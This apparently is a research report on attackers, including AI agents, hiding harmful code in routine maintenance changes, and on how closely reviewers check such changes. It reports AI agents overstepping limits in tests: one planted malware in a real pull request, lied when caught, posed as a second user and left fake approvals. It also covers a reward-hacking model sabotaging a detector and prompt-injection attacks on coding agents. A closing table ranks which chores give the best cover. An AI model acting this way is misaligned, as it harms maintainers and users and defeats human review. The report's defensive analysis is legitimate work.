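In all of these campaigns, the attacker's main advantage was the stolen token. The commit titles may have delayed detection, but no published count shows how many owners saw one of these commits and let it pass. The titles do show which chores the attackers expected people to ignore, and several attackers working separately chose CI/CD upkeep and security checks.

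### A typo fix in PHP

On March 28, 2021, a commit called "Fix typo" appeared in the source code of PHP, the programming language behind most of the world's websites. It listed Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's creator, as its author. The commit added a backdoor that would have let an outsider run code on any website using that version.

Other PHP developers noticed the backdoor within hours, during their routine post-commit review. Nikita Popov, one of the main developers, removed it. A second commit then restored it, this time under Popov's name and with a title that presented the commit as a revert of an earlier change. The developers removed that as well. The backdoor was in a development version and never reached a release.

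Fixing a typo should change a few characters, usually in a comment or a message, but this commit added several lines of working code. Anyone reading it could see that the title didn't fit, even without understanding the backdoor. A small fix is therefore poor cover in a project where people read the commits, though the same title might have hidden the change better in a project with one tired maintainer.

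Popov announced that the project would move from its own Git server, which it suspected the attacker had broken into, to GitHub. He later wrote that the server had probably not been broken into and that a leaked database of user passwords was the likelier cause. The project then reset the passwords. The review had already worked, so most of the remedy concerned who could make changes, as at tj-actions.

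### Disguise and automatic spread

The lock-file title may have misled someone looking at the tj-actions repository. But the attack didn't need a disguise to reach the thousands of projects that used the action, because it spread to them automatically. Their workflows loaded the action by a tag that now pointed to the harmful commit, and their developers never saw that commit.

Some users had pinned the action to one exact commit to guard against moving tags, but many of them still ran the malicious code. Moore's *An Ode to Defense in Depth*, written for the security company Chainguard, explains that Dependabot and Renovate detected what looked like a new version and opened genuine pull requests to move the pin to it, which people then merged. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that maven-lockfile, a tool for pinning dependencies, appeared to have merged the bad version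 automatically.

Renovate's maintainer said that the bot does not merge updates automatically by default. But a harmful version can run without being merged, because a project may run it while testing the pull request. Chainguard escaped partly by luck, since Dependabot had prepared Chainguard's updates a couple of hours before the attack.

Pinning also made the cleanup harder for anyone who had accepted the update. Once GitHub restored the tags, projects that used them were safe again without doing anything. OSV's *GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3* (2025), a copy of GitHub's security advisory, told projects pinned to the malicious commit to change the reference.

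The title, author and diff of each of these updates were accurate, and the malicious code was in someone else's repository, so a monitor looking for deception in the update would have found none. A coding agent told to keep a project's actions up to date could have proposed the same change in good faith. To catch the problem, the agent or its monitor would have had to inspect the new version of the action or wait until someone else had inspected it.

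The October 2026 campaign, by contrast, disguised its changes but spread little automatically, so the attacker needed hundreds of stolen accounts to make a separate commit in every repository. In the tj-actions attack, one token was enough to put more than 23,000 repositories at risk. That attack could have reached more repositories, because the attacker had earlier tampered with the reviewdog action, which sat further back in the dependency chain. Gil and colleagues mapped the public repositories that depended on the reviewdog action, directly or through other actions, and found almost 160,000 at the outermost level of their map.

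In the event-stream attack, a trusted maintainer added a new dependency that looked like ordinary work to anyone who checked. The version range in the manifest then let the harmful change spread automatically.

Waiting before an update helps against automatic spread if someone else runs the new version first and notices a problem. A pinned project that waited two days before accepting new versions would have avoided the tj-actions attack. The same wait would not have protected it from the event-stream attack, because the harmful package stayed available for more than seven weeks.

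Waiting does not protect against a commit that an attacker makes directly in a project's own repository. Checking whether the change matches its description helps more there, and would have exposed the PHP commit described as a typo fix and the fake Dependabot commits. This check is less useful against a workflow called "Security Audit", because a legitimate workflow with that name might also be new and search for credentials, so the reviewer has to find out where the results are sent.

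| Incident | Apparent chore | Means of discovery | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream, 2018 | Adding a small dependency | A warning about an outdated function | npm removed the harmful package and took over event-stream; Copay released a clean version |
| PHP, 2021 | Typo fix, then the reversal of an earlier change | Developers reading new commits | Removal of both commits, a move to GitHub and new passwords |
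| False Dependabot, 2023 | A bot's "fix" | A security company's scanners | Advice to use tokens with narrower permissions |
| tj-actions/changed-files, March 2025 | Lock-file maintenance by Renovate | An unexpected network connection | Clean versions, a revoked token and replacement of exposed secrets |
| GhostAction, 2025 and October 2026 | Adding a security check | Security companies tracing the planted workflows | Deletion of the workflow and replacement of secrets |
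| Gheist, 2026 | Syncing CI settings | Wiz, a security company, tracking the planted branches | GitHub's hold on public runs; reports to GitHub about the accounts |
| wfx, November 2026 | Refreshing a build cache, adding a CI helper | Security companies tracing the attacker's pull requests and commits | Replacement of every secret and cloud role within reach |

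## Have AI agents hidden harmful changes in ordinary coding work?

At least one agent has, during a test. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, offered a real open-source project a working bug fix that contained malware. The test was set by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Nobody had told the agent to attack the project. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behavior outside testing.

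### The test

AISI measures how good AI models are at cyberattacks by putting agents in a cyber range, a simulated network, and giving them a task such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise that compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in the public versions.

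By AISI's count, agents in 10 runs took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

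These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that AISI hasn't established that it tested the two models under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions trace back to one agent's long effort.

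### A crash fix with malware in it

That agent had searched the internet for anything connected to its exercise. It found a repository whose name matched a keyword from the range, and a developer whose email domain matched a record on its own test machine. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent concluded that if it got malicious code into this developer's software, an automatic update would carry the code to a machine inside the range.

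So the agent opened a pull request. AISI's diagram of the incident, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows the title "Fix crash by adding fallback" and a note from the agent that it had reviewed the change and thought it was ready to merge. The fix itself worked. According to The Hacker News, if the maintainer had merged the pull request, the malware would have reached anyone developing the project and, through the release workflow, anyone who later downloaded its installers.

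SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a bystander, University of Texas at Dallas student Sinan Can Demir, caught the attack on the myNetwork project and warned its maintainer in the pull request's public discussion. The agent denied the accusation, altered its earlier changes to look harmless, and then said the malicious code was left over from private testing. It used three versions of the malware, replacing each one after someone objected.

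It also posed as a user of the software from a second account and claimed to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. Outside the discussion, it emailed two developers under invented names and planted a prompt injection for a developer's coding agent to find.

Demir told Reuters that he hadn't realized he was arguing with an AI, and that the replies from the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer agreed and closed the pull request.

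Much of this resembles the xz attack, including the use of an extra account to vouch for the bad version. But the agent was using a new account, had none of Jia Tan's standing with the maintainer, and spent only about 34 hours on the whole effort. The Hacker News credits the outcome to a person who read the diff and commented on it publicly.

AISI's security team noticed the behavior separately on the morning of July 28, when it saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It stopped all the runs within about an hour. But the behavior had started on July 25, and AISI had no monitor watching the agents as they worked, so the people reading the pull request were the only real check on it. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

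### Did the agent know its targets were real?

AISI gives several reasons for caution. The task was hard, and in some runs AISI made it look even harder by mistakenly giving agents on the new range the prompt written for the old one. Those agents wrongly concluded that they couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. The mistake can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents in other runs had the instructions they needed and still misbehaved. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

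Open internet access and the absence of filters made the attacks possible, and Willison thinks the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given those conditions. But those conditions alone don't explain why one agent invented a reviewer, because AISI found no unsanctioned actions in the other 112 runs, where agents worked under the same conditions.

AISI said in August that the evidence was mixed on whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people, and that it couldn't be certain. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that "GitHub is genuinely real", but the agent seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise anyway. If it sincerely believed that, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

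AISI's own follow-up makes that excuse harder to accept. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and tested Mythos 5 in it. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

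These experiments really were simulations, so a model that said so was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating the behavior as important evidence of misalignment. That seems sensible, at least for anyone maintaining software, because malware does the same damage whether or not the agent that wrote it thought its victims were fictional.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, carried out attacks outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Language models simulated the whole environment, so no real person was involved, and AISI again ran the tests with the classifiers off.

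None of these results gives a rate for ordinary use. AISI saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, and every agent had been told to carry out some kind of cyberattack, which is very different from being asked to update a dependency. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls, monitoring during runs and redesigned tests that let it resume most of its evaluations around the start of October.

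### Four break-ins without a cover-up

Anthropic has also assessed four other incidents in which Claude models got into real systems without permission. All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
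- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts, then stopped when it realized that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic had described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had trusted what they wrote too much. It now thinks the models showed biased reasoning (they read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on) and recklessness (they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

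The best evidence for this comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI incident with the evidence in front of it edited. Clearer signs that the environment was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. (The same reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which matters for how far a monitor should rely on an agent's account of itself.)

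Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the four incidents. This contrasts with AISI's test, though Mythos 5 was involved in both. A likely explanation is that the model had no one to persuade in the PyPI attack, because new packages don't need approval, whereas the myNetwork pull request needed a maintainer's approval and then drew an objection. This is a guess from two cases, but if it's right, an agent determined to finish a task may turn to deception specifically when it needs a reviewer's approval, as it normally does in maintenance.

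Anthropic was also judging its own models here. It has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the transcripts and its staff for a separate investigation.

Anthropic then built test scenarios based on the incidents. In one, the model could solve the task only by going outside its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic designed the scenario to bring out this behavior, so even the lower rate is weak evidence of how often it occurs in everyday coding.

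### Sabotage of a safety tool

In all of these incidents, the agents were trying to complete their assigned tasks. In an older experiment, a model worked against the person it was supposed to help.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended work, for example by making a program appear to pass its tests. The researchers took a model early in its development, trained it on documents describing such tricks, and then had it practice on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on.

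The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. In one evaluation, the researchers used it through Claude Code and asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking. In 12 percent of attempts, it deliberately sabotaged the work in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

This fully qualifies as a covert harmful change, since the model appeared to do what the user asked while undermining the purpose of the request. It would also be hard to spot, because a detector designed to miss things looks much like a badly written one.

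The 12 percent applies to a model that researchers had set up to learn cheating, not to one that Anthropic released. The researchers also found that telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting mostly prevented the wider misbehavior, though the model still cheated. The experiment shows that realistic training can produce a saboteur by accident, but not that the agents now doing maintenance are saboteurs.

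### Hidden instructions on GitHub

The remaining evidence concerns prompt injection. Researchers have shown in controlled tests that text planted on GitHub can make well-known coding agents give up credentials. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) investigates how often people try this on real projects.

They searched 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but that an agent receives when it reads the raw version. Nearly all of this material dated from late August 2025 to the end of September 2026. Language models did the first sorting, a further check removed text from projects' own templates, and people reviewed the remaining 5,251 items.

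That left 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI, of which 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million of the items searched. Two-thirds of the 2,281 were notes that projects had left for their own agents. The software had labeled 1,019 items as attacks, and human review confirmed 32 of them. The software had given the other 11 attacks a different label.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent run by the project itself. Seventeen of those agents sorted new issues, five worked in CI/CD workflows and two reviewed code. The other 19 attacks addressed any agent that read them, but 11 of these were the same bait, posted by one account on one day in its own repositories. Excluding those 11, three-quarters of the attacks targeted a project's own agents. Nine attacks named the target's tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently studied the project's workflow.

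| Goal of the attack | Number |
|---|---|
| Steal secrets the agent can reach | 19 |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict, such as marking an issue as already checked | 8 |

Attackers typically put the hidden text after a believable visible report, often a short bug description or a typo fix. Routine maintenance was again the cover, but for an instruction to the agent rather than a change to the code.

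At least 38 of the 43 attacks sought secrets, a forged verdict, or GitHub stars and followers rather than a code change. The clearest exception involved a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot's owner has a coding agent build features that users request. One request for a new command contained hidden text telling the agent to award the requester a million points and keep this secret during review. This would have been a covert harmful change by a steered agent, although the command was a new feature rather than routine maintenance and the prize was points in a game.

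The study counts attempts and doesn't establish whether any live agent obeyed. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 percent of them. No attack succeeded once the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. Some of the attempts may have been security research, since six sent data to services that security researchers favor. But the search left out instructions written in plain view, so the true number of attempts is probably higher.

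Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden notes, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check. Anyone who can comment could write a similar note. They didn't test whether the projects' agents check who wrote one, and they saw no attacker copying a project's real notes. But the agent in the AISI incident had already tried something similar. It left a fake bot message for the next AI agent to read, saying that its pull request was approved and waiting to be merged. A project whose agents act on such messages needs to verify who sent them.

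### How much of this was maintenance?

Only the myNetwork pull request clearly put a harmful change inside a maintenance chore, but the agent chose the chore itself and had to win over a stranger who had no reason to trust it. The AISI incident shows that an agent can come up with the disguise unprompted, and that the disguise failed against a suspicious reader. It doesn't show whether the disguise would work on a developer who was expecting the fix, which is probably the more worrying case.

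The PyPI incident is a partial match. The model used the channel that delivers dependency updates, but it published its own package rather than tampering with the maintenance of an existing one. The other three break-ins did not involve maintenance.

The reward-hacking experiment is evidence that a model can be willing to make harmful changes. The model was writing new code for a research project, and nobody has shown that it would do the same while repairing old code, though it's hard to see why it wouldn't. The GitHub attacks are evidence that maintenance work provides an opportunity for such changes. Outsiders are plainly trying to steer the targeted agents, many of which do upkeep such as sorting bug reports or working in CI/CD workflows, but the study doesn't trace any harmful code change to these attempts.

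The lack of a known case from ordinary use is only mildly reassuring, because neither of the big searches covered the code that agents have written and maintainers have merged, where a successful case would be. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no further incidents as severe as the four. Nakibly and Babo examined what people write to agents on GitHub.

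## How closely do people review maintenance changes?

Someone is supposed to read a change before a maintainer merges it. Project records don't show how carefully reviewers read, so researchers usually count reviewers' comments. This measure is rough, because a reviewer can study a change closely and approve it without commenting, but it is still useful for comparing different kinds of files. The clearest result is that reviewers comment on build specifications much less often than on other code.

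### Build files

*Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) analyzed 502,931 changes to Qt, a toolkit for making applications, and Eclipse, a family of programming tools. Both communities review changes heavily and use Gerrit, a tool that holds a change until someone has reviewed it. The records end in March 2022, before coding agents were in common use, so they show how people review other people's work. The study includes only merged changes with at least one reviewer, and excludes comments from bots and from the change's author.

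| Comparison | Build files with comments | Other files with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Build files and production code, changed together | 7.18% | 14.18% |
| Build files and test code, changed together | 6.59% | 12.45% |
| Build files alone, production code alone | 5.87% | 16.61% |
| Build files alone, test code alone | 5.87% | 12.52% |

Production code here means the program itself, not its tests. The 16.61 percent figure is probably a mistake, because the paper's own counts of files with and without comments give about 11.5 percent, which also fits its reported odds ratio. With either number, a build file was at most about half as likely as production code to get a comment. Most files of every kind got no comments, though, and only 11.79 percent of all changed files got any.

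Review comments on build files were more likely to point out a defect than comments on production or test code. Nejati and colleagues sorted 500 comments on build files by purpose and found that 29.6 percent pointed out a defect. Earlier research using the same categories had found 14.0 percent for production code and 9.0 percent for test code. If build files get half as many comments as production code, but twice the share of those comments point out a defect, then reviewers report roughly as many defects per file in both. Many of the comments missing from build reviews may be questions and social remarks. This comparison is loose because the figure for production code comes from an earlier study with a different sample. It also can't show whether reviewers catch the same share of defects in both, because the total number of defects is unknown.

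The researchers then interviewed nine developers, four of them specialists who maintain build systems. Eight said that reviewing build files matters at least as much as reviewing other code. But eight said that most developers pay little attention to build systems, and one of them called build tools a "necessary evil" that people ignore until they need them. Seven mentioned a lack of expertise, seven said that build files are inherently complex, and six complained of poor tools. A developer who sees a build change often adds the specialists as reviewers and leaves the review to them.

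The interviewees also said they relied on the build as a test. One said that all he cared about was being able to build his program, and that any serious problem would show up as a failure. A Qt specialist was more careful, saying that a successful build indicates that "maybe this is an OK change". The first view is defensible for catching honest mistakes, but it offers no protection against sabotage, because an attacker wants the build to succeed, as it did with the backdoored versions of xz.

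### The Qt developers' objection

Nejati looked for interviewees on Qt's mailing list in July 2022 and mentioned the early finding that build files drew fewer comments. Some of Qt's developers didn't accept it. Macieira (2022), in *Code Review of Build File Changes*, wrote that only two people could review changes to the build system, and that any area with so few reviewers would look similar. Welbourne, in the same thread, guessed that many build changes are trivial, such as adding a new source file to a list or copying another folder's settings with small alterations, so it would be no surprise if nobody commented on them. He said that a fair comparison would have to match build changes with other changes that were about as trivial or serious.

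The published study partly answers this objection. A developer who adds a source file to a list normally adds the file itself in the same change, so the comparison of files changed alone should exclude most such edits. The gap there was about as large as in the mixed changes. But a change that touches only build files can also be trivial, such as raising a version number, and the researchers didn't measure complexity. An unknown part of the gap probably comes from reviewers sensibly not commenting on simple edits.

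Despite the shortage of reviewers, changes to build files alone had an average of 2.52 reviewers, compared with 2.17 for production code and 2.13 for tests. This may reflect the habit of adding specialists, in which case some of the people listed were leaving the reading to someone else. Hilsheimer, another Qt developer, reasonably said he would expect a shortage to make reviews slower, not to make them have less discussion.

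He and Welbourne both noted that Qt's main build developers share an office. Macieira added that he only changes the build system after talking to one of them in a chat channel, so nothing is left to discuss when the formal review starts. The study cannot count such conversations, which seems to me the strongest part of the objection. This point applies less well to coding agents, because an agent may have discussed its task with the developer who assigned it but usually has not discussed the change with the project's build specialist.

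The uncommented changes were mostly trivial, but that is only partly reassuring to someone worried about sabotage. In xz, a stray character in a build check looked trivial and disabled a safety feature. A reviewer has to understand a build file fairly well to know which small edits matter, and most of the interviewees thought their colleagues didn't. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?* proposes an experiment on one possible remedy, a tool that traces what else a build change affects. The experiment has no results yet.

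### Test files

Reviewers also neglect test files, but mainly when the same change includes production code. *When Testing Meets Code Review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) studied more than 300,000 reviews on Gerrit and interviewed 12 developers. Bacchelli (2022), one of the researchers, reports in a set of slides that test files were almost half as likely to draw discussion when they came with production files. The study also found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files, so reviewers had no good reason to skip them.

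Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on six large GitHub projects, including the code editor VSCode and the data library Pandas. They used 68,892 pull requests that had at least one reviewer comment, which is why their percentages are much higher than Nejati's. When production and test files changed together, reviewers commented on 35.90 percent of the production files and 26.71 percent of the test files. When they changed separately, the figures were nearly equal, at 39.27 and 38.06 percent.

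So reviewers do read tests, or at least comment on them, when they have nothing else to review, whereas build files drew fewer comments even alone. Tests usually change along with the program, though, so they could still provide cover. Putting test changes in a separate pull request might be an easy way to get them reviewed more closely, but Sun and colleagues observed existing habits and didn't try this.

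Projects vary a lot around the average in how much attention reviewers give test files. In the whole history of VSCode, reviewers left 236 of their 24,796 comments on test files. In TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, test files got slightly more attention than production files.

Sun and colleagues also asked whether automatic checks make people less careful, by comparing the months before and after each project adopted GitHub Actions. Across all six projects, they found no significant shift in reviewers' attention between test and production code. After they removed VSCode as an outlier, attention shifted toward production code immediately after adoption, with no further trend. In Pandas and Spark, where people had commented on tests fairly often, the rate of comments on test files dropped. In three of the others, it was already close to zero. This is moderate evidence, from a few projects,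 that a passing check replaces some human reading. It may be a good substitute for checking whether the tests run, but it doesn't show whether a new sample file is what its description says it is, which nobody asked about the files in xz.

### Pull requests from agents

Researchers studying coding agents have more often counted merges than comments. In the most direct of these studies, Ghaleb found that projects merged 67.77 percent of agent pull requests that touched CI/CD files and 71.80 percent of those that did not. We would expect a gap in this direction if reviewers were taking extra care over workflows.

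The lower merge rate for CI/CD pull requests is weak evidence that people review them with extra care. The gap is only four percentage points, and it reverses for some agents. Projects merged 58.67 percent of Copilot's CI/CD pull requests and 40.92 percent of its others, and they also merged Devin's CI/CD pull requests at a higher rate. Most of the overall gap seems to come from differences in which agents made each kind of pull request. Codex had by far the highest merge rate, and a calculation from each agent's rates suggests that it made about two-thirds of the non-CI/CD pull requests but less than half of the CI/CD ones. With the same mix of agents in both groups, the gap would nearly disappear.

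Sorting pull requests by purpose gives a different result. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,156 agent pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

| Purpose | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Chores | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| CI | 75.0% |
| Build | 72.5% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |

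The two studies can both be right, because Ghaleb counted any pull request that touched a CI/CD file, including new features that also needed a workflow change. The high rate for chores could mean that agents do them well, or that reviewers hold them to a lower standard. Pinna and colleagues raise both possibilities but can't distinguish between them. Both are also possible for the build changes that Ghammam and Almukhtar studied. Developers merged those at a high rate with few edits, and in several cases warmly praised the agent.

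A merge rate also doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.38 percent of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. On about another 23 percent, the only reviewers were other AI systems. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9 percent. The researchers warn that maintainers may read a change without leaving a record.

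Duma and colleagues also compared pull requests in projects that had both kinds, and found that people visibly took part in 30.1 percent of the agents' and 30.8 percent of the human ones. This suggests that people don't review agents' work less simply because an agent did it. The low overall figure probably has a lot to do with the projects where agents are most active. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) similarly reports that, in the average project, 34.5 percent of agent pull requests and 30.5 percent of human ones were merged without human review.

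The reviews themselves differ more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.63 percent of those on people's pull requests. *3100 Opinions* also describes the reviews of agents' work as less independent, since sometimes the only person involved is the one who submitted the change. That person may know the task well but is also the most likely to want it finished.

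Nejati's finding that build files get less discussion does not clearly carry over to agents' pull requests. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, counted human comments by type of task. Copilot's build changes averaged 1.55 comments and its new features 1.67, while Codex's averaged 0.07 and 0.05. The averages varied far more by agent than by whether the change was maintenance, and 90.6 percent of all the pull requests had no review comments. The task labels describe whole pull requests, though, so the averages would not show whether a build file was neglected within a well-discussed feature.

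#### Infrastructure and instruction files

Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) studied such mixed changes in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, using merged pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both a program and the files that build, test or deploy it. For human developers, the share of changes reviewed by someone else barely differed between those without such files (72.2 percent) and those with them (73.4 percent). For agents, the review rate rose from 47.5 to 53.1 percent when these files were included in one dataset, and fell from 52.5 to 36.2 percent in another. The second dataset contains only about 115 mixed agent changes, so the fall may not mean much, but neither result suggests that infrastructure files reliably make reviewers more alert.

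In the two datasets, between 43.1 and 56.2 percent of the agents' mixed changes were merged without outside review, typically in under 31 minutes. Soualhi and Suleiman also estimate that, among contributors who couldn't merge their own work, the odds of human review were 63.7 percent lower for agents than for people. This is hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' nearly equal figures. The most likely reason for the difference is that they compared pull requests within the same projects and included rejected ones. Agents have also changed a lot since mid-2025, and reviewers' habits may have changed too.

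Agents have also added a new kind of maintenance, the upkeep of their own instruction files. These plain-text files, with names such as AGENTS.md, tell an agent which commands to run and what to leave alone. Changing one line can affect everything the agent does in that project afterward, and no compiler or test will flag the change. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in popular projects and found that 71.9 percent got no substantive review of the instructions. One reason may be that 69 percent of the instruction changes were part of a larger pull request, usually with code.

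This is probably the worst review rate for any file with so much influence, though the files are new and projects may still be working out who should read them. To test whether AI reviewers could make up for the lack of review, Yang and colleagues also gave three agents the same pull requests and the full repository. The agents raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of the concerns in the original reviews. The test covered ordinary quality problems, such as outdated or unnecessary rules, so it doesn't show how well AI reviewers would spot a malicious rule.

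### Approving an agent's commands

People also check coding agents while the agents are working, before there is a pull request. An agent can ask the user for permission before running each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests, but rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for a whole task.

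Most commands are safe and people should approve them, so an approval rate of 97 percent isn't alarming by itself. The contrast with plans suggests that people do exercise judgment when they get one meaningful question instead of dozens of small ones, though users may also reject a plan because they want something different. In a quarter of interactive sessions, people avoided the small questions altogether by starting with permission checks switched off.

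Anthropic tested whether people would stop a clearly dangerous command by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and at some point in each session Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. They caught about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

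Anthropic ran its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow a command, on the same requests. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed only six that the testers had refused.

The results call for caution because Anthropic published the study to justify making the classifier the default in its own product, and doesn't report how often it blocked harmless commands in the experiment. That rate matters because a classifier that refused everything would have stopped all 1,053. Anthropic also reports that, in real use, harmful actions the user hadn't explicitly asked for were less common with the classifier, but that comparison covers only sessions Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged.

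The setting could have biased the testers' results in either direction. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, but they weren't told what was being measured and had no project of their own at risk. The drop from 17 to 5 percent also compares different people, since each session had only one planted command. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, but testers who worked quickly may also have been more likely to reach their fiftieth request.

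The biggest limit in applying these results to maintenance is that the testers judged commands, not diffs. A permission request interrupts someone in the middle of a task and shows them a line or two. A pull request reviewer has the whole change, can take a day over it, and may have colleagues who will also look. Reviewers should therefore catch harmful changes more often than the testers did, at least when they open the diff. The testers' situation is most like that of a maintainer with a long queue of dependency bumps, who makes nearly the same decision over and over and is nearly always right to approve. None of these studies planted a harmful change in such a queue, so they don't show how many a tired maintainer would stop.

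## Which kinds of chore offer the most cover?

Build and release upkeep offers the most cover, followed by dependency bumps, then CI/CD edits. Small bug fixes and documentation offer the least. The table rates eight kinds of chore on the four features of cover, and "high" always means more cover. An asterisk marks a rating based on judgment rather than a study or a known incident.

| Chore | Light review | Hard-to-read diff | Reach | Innocent explanation | Public incident |
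|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build and release upkeep | High: build files draw comments about half as often as program code | High: release archives contain long generated scripts | High: every user runs the result | High*: small technical edits seldom need a reason | xz |
| Dependency bumps and lock files | Medium: agents' chores merge often, but bots' updates don't merge faster than people's | High: lock files are long, and the new code is in another project | High: the new version can run during testing, then ships to users | High*: new versions come out all the time | event-stream; tj-actions; ETHcode, an editor extension (2025) |
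| CI/CD edits | Medium: they merge almost as often as agents' other work | Medium*: short, but only some developers know workflows well | High: workflows often have secrets and publish releases | High: honest edits contain many weaknesses | GhostAction, Megalodon and several others |
| Files that instruct coding agents | High: about 72% of changes got no substantive review | Low: plain text | Medium*: one line affects every later task in the project | High*: projects are still deciding what belongs in them | Miasma, a self-spreading program (2026) |
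| Test files that are not readable text | Medium: tests draw fewer comments when they come with program code | High: the diff shows only that the file changed | Low: the xz files did nothing on their own | High*: odd or damaged samples are normal | xz |
| Configuration migrations | Medium*: no study separates them out | Medium*: long but readable | Medium*: depends on what the settings control | Medium*: a reviewer can check whether the move was necessary | One near match, ETHcode |
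| Small bug fixes | Low: agents' fixes merge less often than most chores | Low: usually a few readable lines | Medium: a fix goes wherever the program goes | Medium: believable until someone reads the diff | PHP, myNetwork |
| Documentation | Medium: it merges often, but nobody has counted the reviews | Low: plain text | Low: no computer runs it | Medium*: most edits need little explanation | wfx, as a title only |

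The chores are ranked by score, with two points for each "high" and one for each "medium". Ties go to the chore with more reach, and incidents don't count. Weighting the four features equally is also a judgment, but the top two places stay the same if any one feature counts double. Lower places can change. For example, if unreadable diffs count double, binary test files tie with CI/CD edits.

### Diffs that few people can read

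Lock files, generated build scripts and binary test files are risky mainly because a careful reviewer may still not see the harm.

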